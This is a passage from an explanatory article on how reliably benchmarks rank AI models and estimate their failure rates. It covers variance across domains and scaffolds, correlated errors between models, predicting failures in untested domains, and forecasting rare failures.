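| H fails | 14% | 26% | 29% | 35% | 26% |
| Average | 11% | 17% | 23% | 29% | 20% |

F's average failure rate is 6 points below the overall average of 20%, and geography's is 9 points below. If there were no interaction, F would fail 20 − 6 − 9 = 5% of the time in geography. It actually fails 8% of the time, so the interaction is 3 points. The squares of the twelve interactions add up to 72, and dividing by 6 degrees of freedom gives an interaction variance of 12.

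The models' averages have a variance of 36. Each average covers four domains, so this figure includes a quarter of the interaction variance of 12, and the variance due to the models themselves is 36 − 12/4 = 33. The domains' averages have a variance of 60 and each covers three models, so the variance due to the domains themselves is 60 − 12/3 = 56.

When ranking models, only the interaction between model and domain counts as noise, because a domain that raises every model's failure rate by the same amount doesn't change their order. The coefficient for ranking is the model variance (33) divided by the sum of the model variance and the interaction variance (12), after dividing the interaction variance by the number of domains tested. It is 33/(33 + 12) = 0.73 for a test in one domain and 33/(33 + 12/4) = 0.92 for a test in four.

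In estimates of a model's failure rate, domain difficulty also counts as noise, because other domains would have given a higher or lower rate. The coefficient is then 33/(33 + 12 + 56) = 0.33 with one domain and 33/(33 + 68/4) = 0.66 with four. The same twelve numbers are therefore more reliable for ranking the models than for estimating their failure rates.

A coefficient r is also the expected correlation between two tests of the same design. If scores are normally distributed, two randomly chosen models rank in the same order on both tests with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This probability is 50% for a coefficient of 0, 76% for 0.73 and 87% for 0.92.

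### Open models on six benchmarks

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied this method to more than 4,000 models on the 2024 edition of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which compares openly available models. It contains no commercial models such as GPT or Claude, and many entries are modified copies of the same few base models. Its six benchmarks test instruction following, mathematics, science, general knowledge and two kinds of reasoning.

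The analysis describes each model by its architecture, the contributor who submitted it and its type of tuning after initial training. The table groups some of the smaller terms.

| Source of variation in scores | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Type of tuning | 1.9% |
| Combinations of contributor, architecture and tuning | 12.5% |
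| Benchmark combined with tuning | 4.9% |
| Benchmark combined with contributor | 3.7% |
| Benchmark combined with architecture | 2.9% |
| Benchmark combined with two of these features | 3.3% |
| Unexplained | 15.0% |

The benchmark is by far the largest source of variation, because some benchmarks are harder for all models. Differences between kinds of model that hold on every benchmark account for about 27% of the variation, and differences that depend on the benchmark account for about 15%. Another 15% or so is unexplained. It could belong to either group, since two models with the same contributor, architecture and tuning can still differ. If it is all noise, the coefficient for ranking models on a single benchmark is 27/(27 + 15 + 15), or about 0.48. If it all comes from lasting differences between individual models, the coefficient is about 0.74.

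The people who build a benchmark choose how hard it is, so the 43% does not measure how much subjects differ in difficulty. One of these six benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard, is a selection of the most difficult tasks from a larger collection. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues treat the contributor's share as a stand-in for training data, computing power and tuning methods that the leaderboard does not record, and warn against reading it as the effect of a person.

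They also compared six explanations for why some items tend to be answered right or wrong together. In their preferred explanation, each answer depends on a *general factor* shared by all items and a second factor specific to the benchmark. They tested it by predicting answers left out of the fitting. A randomly chosen right answer received a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen wrong one 95% of the time, compared with 90% when they used the general factor alone. Benchmark-specific skill therefore improves the predictions modestly.

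Benchmark labels were an imperfect guide to that skill. The more flexible accounts still fitted well when the researchers shuffled items among the benchmarks at random, so some groups of items that models tend to fail together must span more than one benchmark. A tester who sorts results by subject could miss these groups.

Tuning is one source of interaction between model and domain. Models set up to use a chat format scored much higher on the factor specific to instruction following and lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues suggest that training for one may impair the other, but the leaderboard data cannot show whether it does.

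Finally, they ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for tuning and contributor. The rank correlation with the published ranking was 0.86, and another correlation they report implies that about 83% of pairs of models kept their order. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed there, though about 90% of them stayed in the top 10%. Of the models in the bottom 1%, 64% stayed there.

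The researchers conclude that the top positions are very sensitive to noise. Some turnover is inevitable, because the highest of 4,000 scores usually reflect both ability and luck, and the gaps at the top are small. But the two rankings also measure different things. A model that reached the top because it was exceptionally good at following instructions would drop in a ranking by the general factor, even if that skill were real and useful.

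### Ranking models and ranking systems

Agent leaderboards rank whole systems, not just models. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) examined what conclusions such leaderboards can support. Their main data are 29,923 attempts from Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), covering 54 models (counting each reasoning setting as a separate model), 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. As a partial check, they added results from 13 benchmarks in a second collection, the Harbor Index.

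Each HAL benchmark has one coefficient for ranking systems and another for ranking models. When ranking systems, differences between scaffolds are part of the signal, and only the choice of tasks adds noise. When ranking models, an advantage that depends on the scaffold counts as noise because it might disappear with another scaffold.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
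|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Software repair | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
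| AssistantBench | Web research | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Using websites | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A developer choosing between two finished systems can rely on any of these rankings if the tasks resemble those in the benchmark. The rankings of models are much less reliable. With Online-Mind2Web's coefficient of 0.15, two models would keep their order only about 55% of the time in a second test with different tasks and scaffolds.

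Adding more tasks would barely help. The last column gives the limit with an unlimited number of similar tasks, and the largest gain is just under 0.10, on τ-bench. Extra tasks average out the luck of which tasks were chosen, but they don't change each model's advantage or disadvantage in the few scaffolds tested.

These coefficients are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, usually a general one and one made for the benchmark. Hardy, Azam and colleagues also estimated how far two scaffolds would agree on the order of models. On Online-Mind2Web, their estimate is 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58, so the scaffolds could agree moderately well or not at all. On CORE-Bench Hard, it is 0.85 (0.63 to 0.95). The results also depend on their choice of method, since fitting the same equation without Bayesian priors gave an estimated variance between models of zero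 on both AssistantBench and USACO.

Even a sound benchmark can have a low coefficient if the models being compared are nearly equal. The same benchmark might rank a more varied group well.

### The size of each source for agents

Hardy, Azam and colleagues also fitted a single multilevel logistic model to all nine benchmarks. It expresses the variation from each source as a standard deviation on the log-odds scale. According to the fitted equation, a typical model in a typical scaffold fails a typical task about 88% of the time. For each source, the last column gives the failure rates that result from moving one standard deviation in either direction.

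| Source | Standard deviation, log-odds | Failure rate, one standard deviation either way |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.45 | 38% to 99% |
| Task within a benchmark | 2.41 | 39% to 99% |
| Task with scaffold | 1.03 | 72% to 95% |
| Task with model | 0.88 | 74% to 94% |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | 76% to 94% |
| Model | 0.78 | 76% to 94% |
| Benchmark with scaffold | 0.69 | 78% to 93% |
| Benchmark with model and scaffold | 0.55 | 80% to 92% |
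| Benchmark with model | 0.52 | 81% to 92% |
| Model with scaffold | 0.36 | 83% to 91% |

The failure rate depends far more on the benchmark than on the model. Most of the benchmark's effect is common to all models, since the standard deviation for benchmarks is almost five times that for the interaction between benchmark and model. The interaction still matters for comparing models, because it is two-thirds as large as the differences between them. Its 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.80, so it could be slight or about as large as those differences.

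The scaffold and the model have similar average effects, but both estimates are uncertain. The scaffold probably has a larger effect than the model on which tasks get solved, so changing it can change which tasks fail while the overall failure rate stays nearly the same.

The variances (the squares of these standard deviations) show why spreading tasks across benchmarks helps. With b benchmarks, s scaffolds and t tasks in total, the coefficient for ranking models is V(model) divided by the sum of

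- V(model)
- V(benchmark with model)/b
- V(model with scaffold)/s
- V(benchmark with model and scaffold)/(bs)
- V(task with model)/t
- 3.29/(ts), for the chance variation in each attempt

With one scaffold and 900 tasks from a single benchmark, this gives 0.608/(0.608 + 0.270 + 0.130 + 0.303 + 0.005) = 0.46. With 100 tasks from each of nine benchmarks, it gives 0.608/(0.608 + 0.030 + 0.130 + 0.034 + 0.005) = 0.75. The full calculation in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, which allows for uncertainty in the variances, gives 0.44 and 0.75. Dividing the same number of attempts between two scaffolds would raise the nine-benchmark figure to about 0.84.

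Spreading tasks across benchmarks also saves money. The complete HAL evaluation cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and still give a projected coefficient of about 0.71. The coefficient also depends on which benchmarks are included. Removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered it more than removing any other benchmark, mostly because one of CORE-Bench Hard's scaffolds separated the models unusually well.

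The same variances imply much lower reliability for models' absolute scores than for their rankings. If differences in difficulty among benchmarks, scaffolds and tasks count as noise, the coefficient for absolute scores is about 0.07 with one benchmark and 0.28 with nine. Hardy, Azam and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate analysis of percentage scores, where the reliability of absolute scores was near zero on several benchmarks even as the reliability of rankings rose. They conclude that the HAL data cannot support dependable absolute scores for models. This matters for threshold rules, such as releasing a model only if it fails less than 5% of the time, because a different set of benchmarks or scaffolds could move every model across the threshold.

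They checked whether their rankings held elsewhere by comparing them with rankings on four outside benchmarks: BFCL (calling software functions), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (working in a command line), the full SWE-bench Verified, and τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. For each of the last two, they first removed the related HAL benchmark from their data. They measured agreement with *Kendall's correlation*, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order.

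| Outside benchmark | Models compared | HAL average score | Estimated model effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The estimated model effects, which adjust for scaffolds and benchmarks, agreed better with all four outside rankings than simple averages did. On average, they put about 89% of model pairs in the same order as the outside rankings, compared with 73% for simple averages. With so few models, though, all of the 95% intervals for the improvement included zero. In an analysis that combined 52 results, the correlation was also higher for the adjusted estimates (0.63) than for simple averages (0.43). The outside benchmarks test tool use, software and customer service, which HAL also covers, so this agreement does not show that the ranking would hold in very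 different kinds of work.

### Does a general factor make one number enough?

A single score may be enough to describe a model, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. If one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models, a model's position on it should predict how well the model will do in an untested domain.

There is strong evidence that scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together when the models differ widely. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. But these comparisons mix old and new models. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and those two would rank in the same order on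 almost any test.

Correlations are much lower among the models on HAL, which are closer in age and ability. The median Kendall correlation across the 36 pairs of its nine benchmarks is 0.20, so a typical pair of benchmarks ranks about 60% of model pairs in the same order. Epoch AI's correlation of 0.73 corresponds to about 77%. Small numbers of tasks and differences in scaffolds explain some of the disagreement on HAL. But buyers usually choose between recent models, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

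The share of variation that one dimension explains also depends on the models and tests. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) attributes 79.4% of the variance in scores to the first dimension for a group of frontier models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% to a single factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes about half to one dimension in a larger and less complete set of benchmarks.

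Studies disagree even on the number of dimensions. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), with a study by Ilić from the same year, which found one. An ability that all the tested models have, or all lack, cannot appear as a factor, because it produces no differences between them.

Such shares can mislead anyone choosing between two models, because the model that does better on one test may do worse on another. If every test depended equally on the general factor and that factor explained 79% of the variance, any two tests would have a correlation of 0.79, and about one pair of models in five would change order between them. If the factor explained half the variance, one pair in three would change order.

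Epoch AI's analysis found a second dimension, of borderline statistical significance. Models high on it did well on agent tasks but relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o. The author called this dimension "Claudiness." Epoch AI filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models, which weakens the analysis.

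Mathematics also stands out in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), which estimated a separate trait for each academic subject. Most of these traits were close to the general trait, but those for mathematics and physics, at both school and college level, differed from it most clearly. A general score would therefore predict a model's rank less accurately in these subjects. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, the software and mathematics indices keep the general index's estimates of benchmark difficulty and recalculate the models' abilities from one domain's benchmarks.

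Whether the general factor predicts performance in untested domains depends on why it exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything, so a model that gets better at coding should also get better in an unfamiliar field. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world a high general score would predict little about a field that developers had neglected. The second dimension is weak evidence for the contingent world because it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents. An unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for would be a better test, but outsiders seldom know what the training data contained.

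A general factor that predicted the order of models perfectly would still not predict their failure rates. Factor analysis uses correlations, which do not change when every model's score on one test drops by the same amount. Models C and D from the first section keep the same log-odds gap in every domain, yet C's failure rate ranges from 1% to 50%. To work out C's failure rate from its general ability, a tester also needs to know how hard the domain is. For agents, the benchmark is the largest source of variation in the failure rate, so knowing the domain's difficulty matters more than knowing the model's general ability.

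A single score can therefore be enough to choose between models whose scores are far apart, if the domain resembles the ones tested. It is weak evidence for choosing between models with similar scores, and it can't be used to predict how often either will fail.

### Whether different models fail on the same items

If some items are much harder than others for every model, different models will tend to fail on the same ones. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study that found this pattern in commercial text, image and speech systems between 2020 and 2022. Competing systems all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When one system improved, it did so mostly on cases that its competitors already handled correctly.

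Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly.

| Source of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
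| Open LLM Leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even after adjustment for company and architecture, possibly because strong models make few careless errors. A larger share of their errors would then come from misleading questions, common misconceptions or mistakes in the answer key. These models are now old, but the trend suggests that newer ones may share more of their errors.

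Recent results on legal questions fit that expectation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

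Shared failures make a second model less useful as a check. Suppose two models each fail 10% of four-option questions, and a firm accepts an answer only if both give it. The second model fails 10% of the questions that the first fails if their errors are independent, but about 40% if questions vary in difficulty as much as tasks within HAL's benchmarks do. The second column of figures also assumes that when both models are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on HELM.

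| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models fail | 1% | 4% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| First model's errors that the check catches | 97% | 76% |
| Wrong answers among those the firm accepts | 0.4% | 2.8% |

The check is still worthwhile, because it reduces the failure rate among accepted answers from 10% to 2.8%. But a firm that assumed the models fail independently would expect about a seventh as many errors to get through as actually do. Agreement between the models is therefore less reassuring than it appears, especially in domains where many questions mislead both, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

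The same problem affects models that grade other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. Models less accurate than the grader looked better than they were, because the grader accepted every error it shared with them. This effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company. Models more accurate than the grader looked worse than they were, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A grader therefore needs a separate check for each model it grades, as well as in each domain.

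Shared errors can also affect people who apply to several organizations. In a simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

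## Estimating the failure rate in a domain that has not been tested

People often have to decide whether to use a model for some kind of work before anyone has tested it on that work. How well they can estimate its failure rate depends on what data they have. They may have results for every domain and expect only the mix of requests to change, they may have examples of the new domain's items but no results, or they may have only scores from other domains.

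### When only the mix of domains changes

Models A and B both failed on 10% of items in a test with equal numbers of geography, medicine, law and tax items. Suppose a firm expects 60% of its requests to be about tax, 20% about law, 10% about medicine and 10% about geography. It can *reweight* the results by multiplying each domain's failure rate by that domain's share of requests and adding up the products:

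A: 0.6 × 19% + 0.2 × 9% + 0.1 × 7% + 0.1 × 5% = 14.4%

B: 0.6 × 9.5% + 0.2 × 10.5% + 0.1 × 11% + 0.1 × 9% = 9.8%

The two models tied in the test, but A would make almost 50% more errors at this firm.

The reweighted rate is less precise than the original because more than half of it depends on the 200 tax items. A's standard error rises from 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 18%. Uncertainty about the mix matters much less. If the firm estimated the 60% share by sorting 300 of its requests by subject, sampling error in that share would add an error of about 0.3 points.

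Reweighting assumes that the test items in each domain resemble the items in use. In the first section, we supposed that A fails 5% of items about older facts and 45% of items about facts that changed after its training, and that 35% of the tax items were about changed facts. If 60% of the firm's tax questions are about changed facts, A will fail 29% of them, not 19%, and its overall failure rate will be 20.4%, not 14.4%.

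The firm could check the assumption by grading a random sample of its own tax requests, but with 100 requests it would detect a rise in the failure rate from 19% to 29% only about half the time. Comparing the items themselves is easier because nobody has to grade the answers. In the same sample, a difference between 35% and 60% in the share of items about changed facts would be about four standard errors. The firm could then split tax into two domains, changed and unchanged rules, and reweight again. This method works only for features that somebody thinks to compare.

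### Rating what a task demands

A new domain has no failure rate to reweight, but a tester may still be able to predict one from features of its items. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales meant to apply to any text task. Eleven rate how much an item demands of abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs. Five rate the knowledge it requires in broad areas such as the natural sciences. The last two rate how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need for it. A separate number, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

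Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with a written description and three examples for every level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can answer a level 2 question and one in 1,000 can answer a level 4 question. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) replaces this rule of thumb with estimates based on how often people answered particular questions correctly.

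GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check its ratings, five members of the research team rated a sample of 50 items per scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is usually considered good, GPT-4o's agreement with the team averaged 0.86. This agreement alone doesn't show that the ratings predict failures.

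### Fitting an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues define a model's *ability* on a scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, they run the model on all the items and, at each level of the scale, keep only those that have no higher demand on any other scale. This prevents a failure caused by a hard calculation, for example, from counting as a failure of scientific knowledge. They then fit a logistic curve to the success rates at each level and find where it crosses 50%. The 18 abilities make up the model's *ability profile*.

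A model's ability can stay constant while its failure rate changes. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and succeeded on 62% of the items used for that estimate. If the test repeated its level 5 items 500 times, the success rate would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not have changed. To predict from a model's ability how often it will fail, somebody must first rate the items it will face.

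The ability estimates for the strongest models are less certain, because some are above 5, where the test has few items, and because the fitted curve assumes that every model's success rate falls to zero at level 20.

### Predicting success on new items

Zhou and colleagues turned the ratings into predictions by training a separate *random forest*, a method that averages many decision trees, for each of 15 models. Each forest uses an item's 18 ratings and its unguessability to estimate the chance that the model will succeed on it. A tester can estimate the model's failure rate in a new domain by rating a sample of the domain's items and averaging the predicted chances of failure. The tester doesn't need the model's answers to those items or the correct answers.

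They compared this predictor with a random forest that uses the average of numerical codes for the question's words, and with a small language model trained to predict success from the full question. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. *Discrimination* is again how well the predictions separate successes from failures, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Calibration error* is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates after sorting the predictions into ten bands.

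| | New items, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings, discrimination | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Word codes, discrimination | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Trained language model, discrimination | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Demand ratings, calibration error | 1.1 points | 2.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Word codes, calibration error | 3.2 points | 4.7 points | 11.4 points |
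| Trained language model, calibration error | 4.3 points | 7.5 points | 12.1 points |

A new task can be a new subject within a familiar benchmark, such as law questions in the same format as the health questions used for training. A new benchmark usually changes the format and source of the questions as well, so it more closely resembles an unfamiliar domain.

Calibration matters more than discrimination for estimating a failure rate. The error in the predicted overall rate can't be larger than the calibration error, so on new benchmarks, predictions from the demand ratings would usually be within about 4 points of the actual rate, compared with 12 for the trained language model. This is the best reason to use the ratings, since their advantage in discrimination is small except on new benchmarks. But these figures are for all the new benchmarks combined, and the error on any one benchmark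 could be much larger.

A model's ability profile alone is not enough to estimate its failure rate. Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that compares a model's abilities directly with an item's demands, without training a predictor. For GPT-4o, the formula picked out the harder items fairly well, with a discrimination of 0.83 compared with the random forest's 0.88 on familiar tasks, but it estimated the failure rate poorly, with a calibration error of about 13 points.

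A later version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe* summarizes the result as about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. That figure is close to the discrimination scores of 0.88 and 0.87 that the 2025 version reported for the two models on familiar tasks. If it was calculated the same way, it isn't the percentage of predictions that were right, and the corresponding scores on new benchmarks would be 0.83 and 0.82.

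Microsoft reports that the same model can succeed on over 90% of items in one "reasoning" test and under 15% in another, because the second test is harder. A model's good record on tests labeled "reasoning" or "law" is therefore a poor basis for predicting its failure rate on another test with the same label.

### Where trained predictors fail

A predictor can learn patterns that hold only in the tests it was trained on. For GPT-4o, the predictor based on word codes had a discrimination of 0.85 on familiar tasks but 0.40 on new benchmarks. On the new benchmarks, it tended to give a higher chance of success to items that GPT-4o failed than to items that GPT-4o got right. Certain words probably appeared more often in easy questions in some benchmarks and in hard questions in others.

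Demand ratings reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the ratings' discrimination fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute such declines mainly to gaps in the training data, which lacked many combinations of demands and had few items hard enough for the best models. They expect a broader set of items to help but haven't shown that it does. The shortage of hard items would matter more now because today's models are much stronger than o1.

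The predictors were also given cleaner items than most products receive. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with long answers or several valid answers, removed items that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or subjective, and dropped another 12% because two graders disagreed. Predictions will probably be less accurate for a firm whose customers write vague requests.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test predictors of a model's failures, including on a benchmark they were not trained on. Developers train a predictor on results from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and then try it on BIG-Bench Hard. The predictor must make its forecast without seeing the model's answer. The main measure is the share of items a user can accept while keeping the failure rate among them below a limit, such as 5%. The test scores the model and the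 predictor as a pair, because a model that always fails would be perfectly predictable but useless.

The accountancy firm, for example, could use such a predictor to decide which tax questions to leave to A. Before using it in a new area of tax, the firm would need to check that the predictor still identified questions about changed rules there.

Asking people to predict a model's failures is not a good substitute for testing it. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one study in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance, and another in which earlier conversations with a model led people to overestimate the model.

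### When only scores from other domains are available

A tester with no items from the new domain can still ask whether models that do well in one setting also do well in another. Miller, Taori and colleagues found that this was often true of image classifiers (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021). When they plotted each model's accuracy under the original conditions against its accuracy under changed conditions, the points lay close to a line. The pattern held for several kinds of image, including satellite and wildlife-camera images, and for models with different designs and amounts of training data. It was weaker for some artificial changes to images and for a medical test in which models classify tissue.

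In that research, the images changed but the task stayed the same. A language model that moves from law to tax faces a different task, and the evidence for a linear relationship is much weaker in such cases. On Princeton University's agent leaderboard, a typical pair of benchmarks ranked only about 60% of model pairs in the same order, and the outside benchmarks that agreed better with the leaderboard's adjusted rankings covered similar kinds of work.

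Success on one task does not guarantee success on a closely related one. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested language models on 316 tasks in which they estimated the probability of an outcome from a row of data, without any training examples. Performance varied greatly, even among tasks built from the same dataset. The spread of a model's probabilities on a new task helped predict how well it would do, and a tester can measure that spread without knowing the right answers. These performance predictions were still too uncertain to replace a check against known outcomes, but the study recommends using them to decide which tasks look promising enough to test.

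Models' failure rates in a tested domain and a new one can correlate almost perfectly even if every model fails far more often in the new one. Models C and D, similarly, always kept the same order. Suppose four invented models all have six times the odds of failure in the new domain.

| | Familiar domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 5% | 24% |
| Second model | 10% | 40% |
| Third model | 15% | 51% |
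| Fourth model | 20% | 60% |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.99, and on the log-odds scale the models lie exactly on a line. A buyer could use the familiar domain to choose the best model, but that model would then fail almost five times as often as the buyer expected.

The line can help estimate a model's failure rate in a new domain once somebody has tested other models there. If a fifth model fails 8% of the time in the familiar domain, we would expect it to fail 34% of the time in the new one. This is the *same gap* forecast from the first section, so it is too low for a model that is unusually weak in the new domain, as A was in tax.

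The agent leaderboard gives a rough idea of how much other models' results help. The standard deviation between its benchmarks was 2.45 on the log-odds scale, while the standard deviation of a model's particular strengths and weaknesses across benchmarks was 0.52. If a model is expected to fail 10% of the time on a benchmark of average difficulty, the 95% range for a new benchmark of unknown difficulty runs from about 0.1% to over 90%. If other models' results show that the new benchmark is of average difficulty, the range narrows to about 4% to 24%. Where no other model has results, a tester has to use the prediction interval from the model's own rates, which for A was 1.2% to 45%.

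### Failures that are too rare to appear in a test

Some failures, such as helping a user make a chemical weapon, would be unacceptable even if they were extremely rare. Testing can't easily rule them out, because the number of uses can be thousands of times the number of test attempts. By the rule of three, n attempts without a failure are consistent with up to 3N/n failures in N uses. After 3,000 test attempts without a failure, a product with a million requests a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. Ruling out more than one failure a day would take 3 million attempts without a failure, even if the test requests perfectly resembled real ones.

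Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use more information from each request. They measure its *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior. A request can have a small elicitation probability even if its first few answers are harmless. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests grows predictably as the set gets larger, so testers can extend the trend to sets larger than they can test. These numbers are invented:

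| Requests | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

If the second-highest probability is half the highest, the third-highest is a third of the highest, and so on, then trying each of the 10,000 requests once would have about a 1% chance of producing a failure. Yet a million requests would produce one or two failures on average, a risk that the trend would reveal but an ordinary test would almost certainly miss.

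Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. A test of 10,000 requests could support a forecast for 10 million, but a forecast for 10 billion would go beyond that evidence.

Any forecast of this kind assumes that the trend continues and that later requests come from the same population as the tested ones. New users can make the second assumption false, as can attackers, who look for requests that cause failures instead of sending typical ones. The grader also has to be extremely accurate. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000, false alarms will outnumber real failures by about 100 to 1, so people need to check the flagged answers.

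### Testing a small sample first

For ordinary failures, the best way to estimate the rate in a new domain is to test the model there, even on a small sample. If that isn't possible, other models' results in the same domain are a good substitute, because they show how hard the domain is. Demand ratings can help when there are sample items but no results. The model's average in other domains should be the last choice. Reweighting applies only when every domain already has results, so it can't be used for an untested one.

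Predictions are still useful before a test. A firm considering 30 kinds of work can use them to decide which kinds to test first. If a test then gives a failure rate very different from the prediction, the firm should check the grader and the test items.

Before any test in a fifth domain, A's 95% prediction interval was 44 points wide. These are the Wilson intervals after 100 independent items from that domain:

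| Failures in 100 items | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.7% |
| 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 15 | 9.3% to 23.3% |
| 40 | 30.9% to 49.8% |

All of these intervals are less than half as wide as the prediction interval. The items should come from real requests and cover many topics. If the 100 items instead consisted of five on each of 20 rules, with an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the interval for 15 failures would widen to about 8% to 27%, which is still much narrower than the prediction interval.

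The older results add little once new ones are available. If A fails 15 of the 100 new items, partial pooling with its four earlier domains gives an estimate of about 14%, with an interval of 9% to 21%. The 100 new items get about 85% of the weight, and the 800 old ones get the other 15%. At that failure rate, roughly 18 new items would carry as much weight as all 800 old ones.

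## Which claims measured failure rates can support and how to report them

A small test in a new domain supports a claim about that domain. A broader claim, such as that a system is reliable everywhere, requires much more evidence. The table lists claims from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | What the tester needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This system failed x% of the time on this test | A definition of failure, the counts and the settings | A repeat gives a clearly different rate, or a check finds grading errors |
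| It fails less than another system on this test | The same items and grader for both systems, and an interval for the difference | More runs or more items reverse the order |
| It fails less across domains | An interval for the difference in each domain | The other system clearly fails less in one domain |
| It fails less than y% of the time in every tested domain | An upper limit below y% in each domain | The rate in one domain is clearly above y% |
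| It will also do so in new domains | Many domains, sampled from the kind of work in question, and a prediction interval | The rate in a new domain of that kind is above y% |
| AI systems in general fail about x% of the time | A representative sample of systems and of their uses | Another reasonable sample gives a very different rate |

### Claims about one test

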